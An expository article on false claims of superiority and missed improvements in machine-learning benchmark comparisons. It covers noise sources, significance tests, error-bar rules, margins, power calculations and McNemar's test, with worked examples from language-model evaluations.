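# Type-I and type-II errors in machine-learning benchmark comparisons: false claims of superiority and missed improvements

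## Two ways a benchmark comparison can be wrong

A machine-learning benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks mostly to compare methods. If a new method scores higher than an old one, they report that it is better. Chance affects every score, so the comparison can be wrong in two ways. A type-I error, or false claim of superiority, is concluding that one method beats another when it does not. A type-II error, or missed improvement, is failing to conclude that one method is better when it is. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, built a theory of testing around these two errors and noted that an investigator can rarely eliminate them.

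If model A answered 410 of 500 benchmark questions correctly and model B answered 400, then A scored higher on those questions, and we need no statistics to show that. But readers who see "A beats B" want to know whether A would also do better on other questions of the same sort, or after its developers trained it again. That is a claim about average performance that includes unobserved questions and training runs, so the researcher has to infer it from the few that were observed.

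For language models, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the inference explicit by treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of questions. The true score is the average over that population. Most benchmarks are used to learn about more than their own questions, but Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out exceptions. A learner driver facing a published list of test questions cares only about those questions, and someone who wants an AI system to solve a particular open problem in mathematics cares only about that problem.

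### Two equal models and 500 questions each

Suppose that two language models would each answer 80% of all the questions in the population correctly. A researcher who does not know this tests each model on its own random set of 500. On average each model gets 400 right, but one set will happen to be a little easier than the other. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its true value, and for a score of this kind it is

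√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points,

where p is the true accuracy and n the number of questions. The difference between two independent scores inherits the error of both. The squares add, which gives √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points.

A gap at least that large, in either direction, appears in about a third of such comparisons. About 3% of all the comparisons end in an exact tie, so a researcher who always claims that the higher-scoring model is better will make a false claim in about 97 of every 100 comparisons of equal models.

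If one model instead has a true accuracy of 82%, a real lead of 2 points, the standard error hardly changes. The better model still scores lower in about a fifth of comparisons and ties in another 2%.

These errors can occur even when models answer deterministically. Wang gives the example of two deterministic models that get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. The number of correct answers for a model of that accuracy has a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of 2 is very weak evidence that the second model is better.

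### Where the chance comes from

The random draw of questions is only one source of chance in a real comparison. Statisticians of language models call the variation it causes data noise. The training data are also a sample, and a different sample would have produced a different model. Training involves random choices too, such as the initial weights of a neural network and the order in which it processes the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so training with several seeds gives several independent runs. The variation between runs of the same method is called training noise. Finally, a language model usually samples its answers, so the same trained model can answer a question correctly one time and wrongly the next, which is called prediction noise.

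The largest source of variance depends on the setting. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) retrained models on five deep-learning tasks, 200 times for each source of randomness, while holding the other sources fixed. Resampling the data changed the scores most. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about as much as changing the order of the examples. Repeating the tuning of the training settings, which researchers seldom do, added on average as much variance as changing the initial weights.

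More recent work on language models has found other orderings of these sources of noise. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs that differed only in their seed was roughly twice the sampling error, which was ±3.4 points for a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Prediction noise can also be considerable, especially for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found that an agent's score shifted by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run one picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to suppress random choices.

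### Two trained models or two training methods

Whether training noise belongs in the calculation depends on the claim. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) illustrates this with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells wants the single most accurate classifier it can find, because every instrument will run that same program. A company that sells an e-mail program that learns each user's idea of junk mail needs the learning algorithm that tends to produce good classifiers from new data. In Dietterich's list of nine possible questions, a "large" sample is one that leaves enough data for a separate test set.

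| What the researcher wants to know | Large sample | Small sample |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is this classifier? | 1 | 2 |
| Which of two classifiers is more accurate? | 3 | 4 |
| How accurate are the classifiers that an algorithm produces? | 5 | 6 |
| Which of two algorithms produces more accurate classifiers? | 7 | 8 |
| Which of two algorithms is better on new domains? | 9 | 9 |

A leaderboard of released models addresses question 3. Someone proposing a new training method is asking question 7 or 8 and usually hopes the answer extends to question 9, which Dietterich thought perhaps the most fundamental and difficult of all. His own tests and their error rates concern question 8. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, condenses the list to three comparisons: of predictors on one task, of learning algorithms on one task, and of learning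 algorithms across tasks.

The 500-question example can answer only question 3. Even with 50,000 questions, one trained model from each method cannot show whether retraining would reverse the ranking. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, split the variance accordingly. If every run gets its own fresh test questions, each method contributes

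(training variance + question variance) / number of runs

to the variance of the measured difference. A larger test set shrinks only the question variance. Only more runs can reduce the rest.

In practice, researchers score all runs on the same test set, so more runs give a more precise estimate of the difference *on that test set*. If one method happens to suit those particular questions, no number of runs will reveal it. Resampling the questions can show how much the result might depend on which questions were sampled, but if the whole benchmark is unrepresentative, only other benchmarks or an explicit model of how benchmarks arise can help.

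The same division applies to systems that leave the language model unchanged and rewrite the text it works from. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) study methods that repeatedly revise an agent's prompts or written skills. A researcher testing whether one finished prompt improves the agent on a given set of tasks has to account only for the noise between repeated evaluations. Comparing two prompt-writing methods is harder because each run of a method writes a different prompt.

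### From a gap to a verdict

To allow for chance, a researcher starts from the null hypothesis, usually that the two methods perform equally well on average. A test is a rule for deciding from the data whether to reject that hypothesis. Most tests use a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. In the 500-question example, a gap of 2.5 points has a p-value of about 0.32, and a gap of 5 points has a p-value just under 0.05. If the p-value is below the significance level, or alpha, which is 5% by convention, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and calls the difference significant.

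Neyman and Pearson saw a test as a "rule of behaviour" that limits how often someone who follows it will be wrong in the long run, without showing whether a particular hypothesis is true. The table compares the truth with the verdict of a researcher who announces a winner only when the gap is at least 5 points.

| Verdict | Truth: both models at 80% | Truth: 82% against 80% |
|---|---|---|
| One model is better | Type-I error, about 5% of comparisons | Correct, about 12% |
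| No significant difference | Correct, about 95% | Type-II error, about 88% |

The choice of alpha determines the left-hand column. The right-hand column also depends on the size of the true lead and the number of questions. The 12% is the power of the comparison, the probability that it detects a real difference of that size. The researcher who always picked the higher score had the opposite problem, making false claims in 97% of comparisons between equal models but missing a 2-point lead in only 22% of the comparisons where one existed.

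Because of the lower right-hand cell, a nonsignificant result is not evidence that two methods are equal. Knopov and Shvai observe that researchers routinely treat it as such, often after two or three training runs per method. In the example, the comparison yields "no significant difference" about seven times in eight despite a real lead of 2 points.

Researchers seldom learn which cell of the table a comparison falls in. They can find out with a self-comparison, which tests a method against another set of its own runs. The null hypothesis is then true by construction, so every significant difference is a type-I error. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compares two sets of five runs from the same program, which it first presents as two different algorithms that learn to control a simulated robot. The learning curves separate, and the difference has a p-value of 0.031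 on a standard test and is also significant on a second test. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) compares 52 pairs of runs in which an identical agent differed only in its seed, and finds a significant difference at the 5% level in 3 pairs. That is close to the expected 2.6, but the pairs share runs, so the count cannot settle whether the test's error rate is right.

There is also a cheap way to improve the odds. In the example each model had its own questions, so one might have drawn the easier set. Wang compares this to judging two students by exams from different years. A paired comparison gives both models the same questions and analyses the difference question by question, so that shared difficulty cancels out. Miller gives the standard error as

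√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r),

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. With r = 0.5 the standard error in the example falls from 2.5 points to 1.8, and the model with the true 2-point lead comes out behind in about 12% of comparisons instead of 20%. The assumed correlation is realistic. Across many language-model benchmarks Wang found that the standard error of a paired difference is about as large as that of a single model's score, which is what r = 0.5 implies for two models of similar accuracy.

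### What each error costs

Neyman and Pearson left it to the investigator to balance the two errors. They recalled Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should require for a conviction. They wrote that whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment and on the danger that released criminals pose.

When a paper falsely claims that a method is superior, other researchers spend time on a method that adds nothing. The false claim can also cause later improvements to be missed. New methods are then compared with a score that was partly luck, so a real but modest improvement may look like no improvement at all.

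The harm from these errors is easiest to measure where software makes the decisions unattended. Some agents propose changes to their own instructions and keep any change that raises their score on a small set of questions. In the 500-question example, that rule would accept a worthless change nearly half the time. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) ran small language models under this rule with 40 questions and no substantial improvement to find. Each run kept 13 to 21 changes, of which 72% to 100% brought no gain on 120 fresh questions, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. A sample of 120 is also noisy, so some changes may have been misclassified, but hardly enough to alter the conclusion.

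Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Over repeated rounds of revision, the recorded gains grew to between 6.9 and 9.0 points. When they re-evaluated the same revisions eight times per task, the changes ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points. In *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), a team of AI agents runs machine-learning experiments that all modify the current best program, so a change adopted because of a lucky score would affect everything built on it. To guard against this, the agents repeat any improvement within the measured range of noise on a second seed before they adopt it.

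Missed improvements are harder to count because hardly anyone replicates an idea that its inventor has dropped. Colas and colleagues describe the harm as a lost opportunity to publish a real finding. Zeng and colleagues could observe missed improvements directly because they kept the rejected candidates. Among 100 written skills for an agent, the best ones for each task outperformed what luck alone would produce by more than 3 points, so there were real improvements to find. But a selector given one attempt per skill picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, which is no better than chance.

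A stricter rule does not prevent missed improvements and may cause more of them. When ZayxShawn planted a moderate improvement worth about 18 points, a rule that required statistical evidence accepted no false changes but captured only 14 of those points. Keeping whatever scored higher captured all 18, but 17% of the changes it kept were false.

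## What the significance level guarantees

A researcher chooses the significance level, alpha, before looking at the results, and it determines how large a measured difference must be to count as significant.

1. Assume the null hypothesis, that both models would answer 80% of all the questions in the population correctly.
2. Work out how the measured gap would then vary by chance. It would follow roughly a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero with a standard error of 2.5 points.
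3. Find the gap that chance alone would exceed, in either direction, with probability alpha. For an alpha of 5% this is 1.96 standard errors, or 5.0 points.
4. Declare a difference if the measured gap is at least that large.

An alpha of 1% raises the threshold to 2.58 standard errors, or 6.5 points. This reduces false claims of superiority, but it also lowers the chance of detecting a real lead of 2 points from about 12% to less than 4%.

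In practice, the researcher has to estimate the standard error from the data. This hardly matters with 500 questions, but with only a few training runs the estimate is unreliable, so the t-test requires a larger gap. If both methods have the same variance, the 5% threshold is 2.31 estimated standard errors with five runs per method and 4.30 with two.

The significance level, alpha, guarantees that a test will find a difference in at most a share alpha of the comparisons in which the two methods do not differ, provided that the test's assumptions hold. These usually include independent measurements and scores that follow a certain kind of distribution. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) reports simulations in which the actual false-positive rate often differed from alpha. In one, one method's scores came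 from a normal distribution and the other's from a skewed distribution with the same mean and twice the spread. At an alpha of 5%, the tests that compare means had a false-positive rate of about 10%, even with many runs. The guarantee also covers only one test at a time, so a researcher who runs several has several chances of a false claim.

### Alpha, the p-value and the chance that a claim is false

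Unlike alpha, the p-value is computed from the data. If the null hypothesis is true, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it falls below 0.05 in 5% of comparisons. Rejecting the null hypothesis whenever p is below alpha therefore keeps the type-I error rate at alpha.

Someone who repeatedly applies the 5% rule to methods that are equal will claim a difference in one comparison out of 20, on average. This error rate describes the rule, not any single result. Even the 2019 guide blurs this distinction when it says that a p-value of 0.05 leaves one chance in 20 of claiming a difference that does not exist.

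The share of claimed improvements that are false depends on the significance level, alpha, but also on how many of the tested ideas work and on the power of the tests. If a laboratory tests only worthless changes at the 5% level, every improvement it announces is false, while a laboratory whose changes all help can use the same alpha and almost never announce a false improvement. Alpha is therefore not the probability that a given claim is false.

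The confusion is common in published work. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) quotes a paper that concluded "at the 90% confidence level" that its method outperformed the others. This sounds like a 90% probability that the method is better, which a significance test does not provide. The same mistake occurs with large p-values. Benavoli and colleagues compared two classifiers, naive Bayes and its refinement AODE, on 54 datasets. On one dataset the p-value was 0.622, and they warn that readers may take this to mean a 62.2% probability that the classifiers perform equally well. The American Statistical Association explicitly rejects this reading in a 2016 statement, which Williams reproduces in part.

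### One-sided and two-sided tests

The test described above is two-sided, so a large gap in either direction leads to rejection of the null hypothesis that the true difference is zero. When the methods are equal, a 5% test therefore rejects in favour of the new method in 2.5% of comparisons and in favour of the old one in another 2.5%. A researcher who would announce only a win for the new method has a 2.5% risk of making a false claim, half the nominal 5%.

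A one-sided test has a different null hypothesis, that the new method is *no better than* the old one:

true score of new method − true score of old method ≤ 0.

Only a large gap in the new method's favour counts against this hypothesis, so the researcher can put the whole 5% on that side. The threshold falls from 1.96 standard errors to 1.64, or from 5.0 points to 4.2 in the example.

This null hypothesis covers a range of possibilities with different error rates. The new method passes the threshold in 5% of comparisons if the two methods are exactly equal, but in fewer than 1% if it is really 2 points worse. The error rate is guaranteed to be "at most" alpha because it is highest when the methods are equal.

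Colas and colleagues allow a one-sided test when the researcher has a prior view about which algorithm performs best. That condition is rather weak, since nearly everyone who proposes a method expects it to win. A one-sided test is better justified when people would keep using the old method whether the new one is worse or merely no better, because there is then little point in distinguishing the two cases. The researcher must still choose the direction before seeing the scores. Someone who first checks which method is ahead and then runs a one-sided 5% test in that direction will declare a winner in 10% of comparisons between equal methods.

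### Reading a winner off the error bars

Many comparisons involve no significance test. Researchers print the higher mean in bold, or readers check whether the error bars overlap. These habits are also decision rules, and we can calculate their type-I error rates.

If two methods perform equally well, bolding the higher mean favours the new one half the time, ignoring ties. If they differ, it can favour the worse one. The 2019 guide illustrates this with three runs of each of two algorithms, where the algorithm with the lower true mean happens to have the higher sample mean.

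Suppose that the two scores are independent and have the same standard error, *s*. Error bars that extend one standard error to each side stop overlapping when the gap between the scores exceeds 2*s*. The standard error of the difference is √2 × *s*, so this gap is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 standard errors of the difference. Chance produces a gap that large in about 16% of comparisons between equal methods. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so two such intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 2.77 standard errors of the difference, which happens by chance in about 0.6% of comparisons between equal methods.

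| Rule for declaring a winner | Gap needed with 500 questions each | False claims, either direction | False claims for the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score wins | Any | 97% | 48% |
| Bars of one standard error do not overlap | 3.6 points | 16% | 8% |
| One-sided 5% test | 4.2 points | 5% | 5% |
| Two-sided 5% test | 5.0 points | 5% | 2.5% |
| 95% intervals do not overlap | 7.0 points | 0.6% | 0.3% |

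*Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives the same figures, 16% and 0.6%, for large samples of equal size. A simulation in *Contrasting Diversity Values* supports the second figure. When samples came from identical populations, their 95% intervals failed to overlap in 0.5% of 10,000 iterations. Intervals of 84% failed to overlap about 5% of the time, so checking them for overlap approximates a 5% test. Cumming is wary of using 84% intervals because readers would probably mistake them for 95% intervals.

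Claiming a difference only when two 95% intervals do not overlap is a safe rule against false claims, but it misses real improvements that a proper test would find. In *A Primer on Visualizations for Comparing Populations*, Wright, Klein and Wieczorek (2019) prove that when two such intervals do not overlap, the interval for the difference always excludes zero, because √(a² + b²) is never larger than a + b. The converse is false. In their counterexample, average commuting times are 24.51 minutes in Colorado and 24.11 in Michigan. The 90% intervals overlap, yet the 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.05 to 0.75 minutes, which excludes zero.

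The rule becomes much stricter in a paired comparison because the standard error of the difference is smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, bars of one standard error separate by chance in about 5% of comparisons, and 95% intervals do so in roughly one in 11,000. Armstrong and Poirier (2025) conclude in *Decoupling Visualization and Testing when Presenting Confidence Intervals* that no general rule can determine significance from the intervals alone, because the answer depends on this correlation and on the ratio of the two standard errors.

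How often error bars separate by chance also depends on what they represent. Some authors draw the standard deviation of the individual runs, which for five runs is more than twice the standard error of their mean. With five runs per method, bars of one standard error separate by chance in about a fifth of comparisons, and bars of one standard deviation in fewer than 2%. Under a conference checklist reproduced in *Express Language Modeling* (2026), authors may use either kind but should state which.

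Even experienced researchers find such charts hard to read. *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005) reports a study in which 473 researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine journals adjusted a chart until they judged two means to be just significantly different. Many did not adequately distinguish confidence intervals from standard error bars or consider whether the means were independent. The straightforward solution is to report a confidence interval for the difference itself, calculated from paired scores where available, and check whether it contains zero.

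### The objection that no two methods are equal

Everything so far has concerned methods that perform equally well. Some statisticians think that such methods do not exist, and one can build an argument on this that alpha is pointless:

1. Two different methods never have exactly the same average performance.
2. A type-I error can occur only if two methods have exactly the same average performance.
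3. Therefore, nobody who compares two different methods ever makes a type-I error.

The first premise has considerable support. Benavoli and colleagues state that no two classifiers are perfectly equivalent in accuracy. *REACT to NHST* (2023) quotes the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who held that a null hypothesis of no difference can be true only in a computer simulation. He questioned whether rejecting a hypothesis that is always false means much.

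Two training methods that really differ are very unlikely to have exactly the same average accuracy, so we can assume that the true difference between them is not zero. It is zero only in special cases, such as when a method is compared with itself or when a supposed improvement only changes code that never runs.

The argument fails at its second premise. The premise is correct for a two-sided null hypothesis if a type-I error means only rejecting that hypothesis when it is true. But a researcher who rejects the hypothesis normally also says which method is better, and that claim can be false even though the methods differ.

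Suppose the new method is 0.1 points worse than the old one, and a researcher again tests each on 500 questions. A two-sided 5% test finds a significant difference in about 5% of comparisons, just as it would for equal methods. The old method scores significantly higher in 2.7% of comparisons and the new one in 2.3%, which means that 45% of the significant results favour the wrong method. Although the null hypothesis is false, these wrong results are type-I errors in the sense that matters for benchmarks, since the researcher concludes that one method beats another when it does not.

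Alpha also limits the probability of a significant result in favor of the worse model. For a two-sided 5% test, this probability approaches 2.5% as the true difference approaches zero, and it never exceeds that figure. For a true difference of 2 points, it is about 0.3%.

The one-sided null hypothesis, that the new method is no better than the old one, can be true without an exact tie. It is true whenever the new method is even slightly worse. If half of all proposed changes to a well-tuned system do a little harm, the null hypothesis is true for that half.

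Both replies show that false claims of superiority occur among unequal methods, but they don't fully answer the objection. If the new method is better by 0.1 points, a significant result in its favor is not an error on either account, even if the gain is too small to matter.

### Large samples and gains too small to matter

The test statistic is the measured gap divided by its standard error, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. With a hundred times as many questions, the gap needed for significance is therefore ten times smaller. In the example, a two-sided 5% test requires a gap of 5.0 points with 500 questions per model, 0.5 points with 50,000 and 0.05 points with 5 million. With 5 million questions, a true lead of 0.1 points would be significant about 98% of the time.

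The p-value thus depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data. To separate the two, Williams recommends also reporting an effect size. Cohen's *g*, an effect size for right-or-wrong answers, is calculated only from the questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. It equals the leading model's share of those questions minus one half, and by convention a value below 0.05 is negligible.

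Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 questions. Exactly one model is right on 100 of them, A on 53 and B on 47, so A leads by 1.2 points and *g* is 0.03. McNemar's test, a standard test for such paired answers, gives a p-value of 0.62. If every count were a hundred times larger, the benchmark would have 50,000 questions, with only A right on 5,300 and only B right on 4,700. The lead and *g* would be the same, but the p-value would be about two in a billion.

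Benavoli and colleagues give a real example from their comparison of naive Bayes and AODE. On a hepatitis dataset, the p-value was 0.077 with 15 measured differences in accuracy and 0.048 with all 100, although by their account the differences lay within 1 percentage point. This example is less clear than the arithmetic above because the 100 measurements came from repeatedly splitting the same data. The test corrects for this overlap, and under that correction further splits would hardly have reduced the standard error. Two other datasets show how poorly a p-value measures the size of a difference. Both gave p-values of about 0.001, but the individual differences ranged over about 35 points on one and about 7 on the other.

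The remedy is to put the smallest gain that matters into the null hypothesis. If a gain of up to 1 point is of no practical interest, the researcher tests the hypothesis

true score of new method − true score of old method ≤ 1 point.

With 500 questions per model, a one-sided 5% test now requires a measured lead of 1 + 4.2 = 5.2 points. With 5 million it still requires 1.04 points, so no amount of data will make a lead of 0.1 points significant. This also resolves the rest of the objection, because the null hypothesis is now true of every trivially better method, and alpha limits how often the researcher will declare one of them better by more than the margin.

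Choosing the margin is difficult. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) treats two classifiers as practically equivalent if their mean accuracies differ by less than 1 point. Williams mentions the same figure but notes that it should depend on how good the classifiers already are. At 95% accuracy, one more point removes a fifth of the remaining errors, while at 75% it removes only one in 25. Bouthillier and colleagues instead set their margin on the probability that a run of the new method beats a run of the old one. The researcher should fix the margin before seeing the scores, since a margin chosen afterwards could be picked to produce either verdict.

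Williams, like Benavoli and colleagues, would go further and replace significance tests with Bayesian analysis. This combines the data with a prior distribution, which expresses the researcher's earlier assumptions, and gives the probability that the true difference lies below, within or above the margins. These probabilities come much closer to answering the question researchers have. In Williams's version, the researcher reaches a verdict only if one of the three is at least, say, 95%. But the probabilities depend on the prior, and a 95% threshold does not guarantee that the long-run rate of false claims stays at or below 5%.

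A margin also lets researchers support a claim that two methods are practically equal, which a nonsignificant result cannot do. *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (2016) explains that an equivalence test starts from the opposite null hypothesis, that the difference is *larger* than the margin. The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests, one against each end of the range from the negative to the positive margin. If both tests reject their null hypotheses, the researcher concludes that the true difference lies inside that range.

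*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, uses this procedure because it has more than 11,000 paired trials, enough for even an unimportant effect to be significant in a test against pure chance. The study reports the smallest margin that would pass the test, rather than choosing one, so that readers can judge whether an effect of that size matters. For a difference between two models, this margin is the size of the measured gap plus 1.64 standard errors. If both models in the 500-question example scored 80%, the margin would be 4.2 points. To establish that they were within 1 point of each other, the researcher would need about 8,700 questions for each model, even if the measured scores were identical.

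## Statistical power and the smallest detectable improvement

Keeping alpha at 5% does not ensure that a comparison can find a real improvement. With 500 separate questions for each model, the two-sided test detected a true lead of 2 points in only about 12% of comparisons. A researcher can calculate this detection rate, called the power, before collecting any data and use the same calculation to decide how much data to collect.

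### Two overlapping curves

If a researcher trains a model 16 times with each of two methods, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, the standard error of the difference between the two average scores is 5 × √(2/16), or about 1.77 points.

If the methods are equally good, the measured gap follows a bell curve centred on zero. If the new method is really 5 points better, the curve has the same width but is centred on 5. The two-sided 5% test declares a difference when the gap is above 1.96 × 1.77 ≈ 3.5 points or below −3.5. When the methods are equally good, each of these happens 2.5% of the time, so the type-I error rate, α, is 5%. When the new method is 5 points better, the gap is above 3.5 points about 81% of the time. This is the test's power, and the remaining 19% is the type-II error rate, usually written β.

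The sample-size formula follows from this picture. In any normal curve, 80% of the area lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. For 80% power, the threshold therefore has to sit 0.84 standard errors below the true gain. It also sits 1.96 standard errors above zero, so the true gain must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. With *n* runs per method the standard error is σ√(2/n), and solving for *n* gives

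n = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)²σ²/δ².

- *n* is the number of runs of each method.
- z_α/2 is the threshold in standard errors, 1.96 for a two-sided alpha of 5%.
- z_β is the distance from the threshold to the true gain, 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.
- σ is the standard deviation between runs. If the methods differ in this respect, the sum of their two variances replaces 2σ².
- δ is the true gain that the researcher wants to be able to detect.

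For 80% power at an alpha of 5%, the formula reduces to about 15.7 × σ²/δ². With a standard deviation of 5 points it gives these numbers:

| True gain | Runs per method |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 |
| 3 points | 44 |
| 2 points | 98 |
| 1 point | 392 |

The number of runs needed to detect an improvement is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. Halving the standard deviation between runs reduces the number needed to a quarter.

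The conventional 80% power target allows a type-II error rate four times the usual alpha. Reaching 90% takes about a third more runs. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* describes how power levels off as samples grow. In the example with a 5-point gain, doubling the runs from 8 to 16 raises power from about 46% to 78%, and doubling them again to 32 raises it to 98%.

The 78% for 16 runs is slightly below the 81% calculated above because it accounts for the t-test's higher threshold. For moderate samples, this correction adds about one run per method, so detecting the 5-point gain takes 17. The correction matters more for very small samples. For a 10-point gain, the formula gives four runs per method, but four runs have only about 65% power, and even five fall just short of 80%.

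A worse problem is that the researcher needs a value for σ before starting. This usually comes from a pilot study, and small pilots measure σ badly. Colas and colleagues consider a five-run pilot that understates the standard deviation by 40%, an error they treat as large but possible. For a gain of 0.9 true standard deviations, a researcher relying on this pilot would choose 7 runs per method instead of the 17 needed, and the one-sided test that Colas and colleagues use would have a power of a little under 50%. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot and then more runs in the experiment than the formula prescribes.

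### The minimum detectable effect

Often the budget or the benchmark already fixes the sample size. The researcher can then turn the formula round and solve for δ:

minimum detectable effect = (z_α/2 + z_β) × standard error ≈ 2.80 × standard error.

The smallest detectable improvement is the smallest true gain that a comparison detects with 80% power. With five runs per method and a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, it is 8.9 points, or about 10 after the small-sample correction. When two models with accuracy near 80% each answer a separate set of 500 questions, it is 7.1 points.

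*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) warns against confusing the minimum detectable effect with the significance threshold. In the 500-question example, the threshold is 5.0 points, so a measured gap of 6 points is significant even though it is smaller than the minimum detectable effect. A *true* lead of 5.0 points, however, would produce a significant gap only about half the time, because chance pushes the measured gap below the threshold as often as above it. The comparison can still detect true gains smaller than the minimum detectable effect, but it misses more than a fifth of them.

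Calculating the smallest detectable improvement before running an experiment can show that the experiment is hardly worth running. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) examines whether emotional narratives sway the decisions of language models. With 20 repetitions per condition, a single comparison could reliably detect only a change of more than 40 percentage points in the approval rate. Pooling all 14,618 decisions lowered this threshold to about 2 points.

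Collecting several answers to each question reduces prediction noise and sometimes takes fewer resources than adding questions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) retells an example of Miller's in which this lowered the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points with the same questions. It also advises adding a margin when the noise estimate comes from a pilot.

### McNemar's test for right-or-wrong answers

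McNemar's test uses only the questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly, because the others do not help to decide which model is better. If the two models are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be the one that answers such a question correctly.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a small example with 20 problems. Both methods solve 7 and both fail on 4. The new method alone solves 8, and the old method alone solves 1. The test computes the probability that nine tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 8 to 1. This probability is 20/512, or about 0.04, so the difference is significant at the 5% level. If the old method alone had solved one of those 8 problems instead, the split would have been 7 to 2 and the p-value 0.18.

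With more disagreements, the normal curve replaces the coin tosses. If *b* questions favour one model and *c* the other, the test statistic is

z = (b − c)/√(b + c),

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if z is beyond 1.96 in either direction.

The power of this test depends on how often the models disagree. Each question adds +1, −1 or 0 to the difference in their correct-answer counts. If they disagree on a share *d* of *n* questions, the standard error of the gap in accuracy is about √(d/n), and the minimum detectable effect is about 2.80 × √(d/n). In *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026) propose that researchers commit to this number before they test whether a compressed language model has lost accuracy. They trace the calculation to Miettinen (1968).

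| Questions on which the models disagree | Minimum detectable effect with 500 questions | Questions needed to detect a 2-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 980 |
| 10% | 4.0 points | 1,960 |
| 16% | 5.0 points | 3,140 |
| 32% | 7.1 points | 6,280 |

Two models with 80% accuracy and unrelated errors would disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the questions, so the last row matches the result for separate question sets. A correlation of 0.5 between their scores halves the disagreement to 16%, which also halves the number of questions needed. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar reduction across 40 comparisons of real models, with the paired calculation requiring a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than the unpaired one.

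A smaller gap can be stronger evidence than a larger one if fewer answers changed. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, adding evidence to a model's input changed whether the model was right on only 2.5% to 7.5% of the questions. A 3.0-point gain from that method was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from choosing different video frames, which changed many more answers.

A gap of a given size is harder to detect when the models disagree on more questions, even though the test uses only those questions. The additional disagreements must split evenly between the models to leave the gap unchanged, so they add noise without adding to the lead. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents respect the limits of their authorisation, has 45 paired scenarios for each comparison. Its minimum detectable effect is about 18.5 points if the two conditions disagree on 10 scenarios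 and 42.4 points if they disagree on all 45.

A researcher who can estimate the disagreement rate can correct the size of a test set before running the test. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for measuring the fairness of language models, increased its test of one-sided refusals from 30 pairs of prompts to 50 because 30 could have revealed only flagrant bias. The larger test is still coarse, since detecting a 3-to-1 imbalance among the disagreements takes about 30 disagreeing pairs, or 60% of the 50.

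### Estimating power by simulation

Some comparisons have no convenient formula. BLEU, a common score for machine translation, is calculated from a whole set of sentences and is not an average over them. In human evaluations, both the raters and the texts vary. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend estimating power by simulation, which works for almost any test:

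1. Choose the test, alpha and a sample size.
2. Assume a true difference between the methods, and whatever else is needed to generate artificial results, such as the disagreement rate or the variation between raters.
3. Generate one artificial set of results of the chosen size and run the test on it.
4. Record whether the test finds a significant difference in the right direction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times. The share of successes is the estimated power.
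6. Try other sample sizes and other assumptions.

Card and colleagues consider a benchmark of 500 questions on which a new model is 2 points better than an old one and the two models disagree on 10% of questions. The new model alone is then right on 6% of questions and the old model alone on 4%, which are the only probabilities McNemar's test needs. In the simulation, the test finds the improvement about 25% of the time. The formula above gives 29%, and the difference is probably because some versions of McNemar's test are slightly stricter than the normal curve implies. With 2,000 questions, the power is nearly 80%. Power would also be adequate with 500 questions if the models disagreed on only 2.5% of them.

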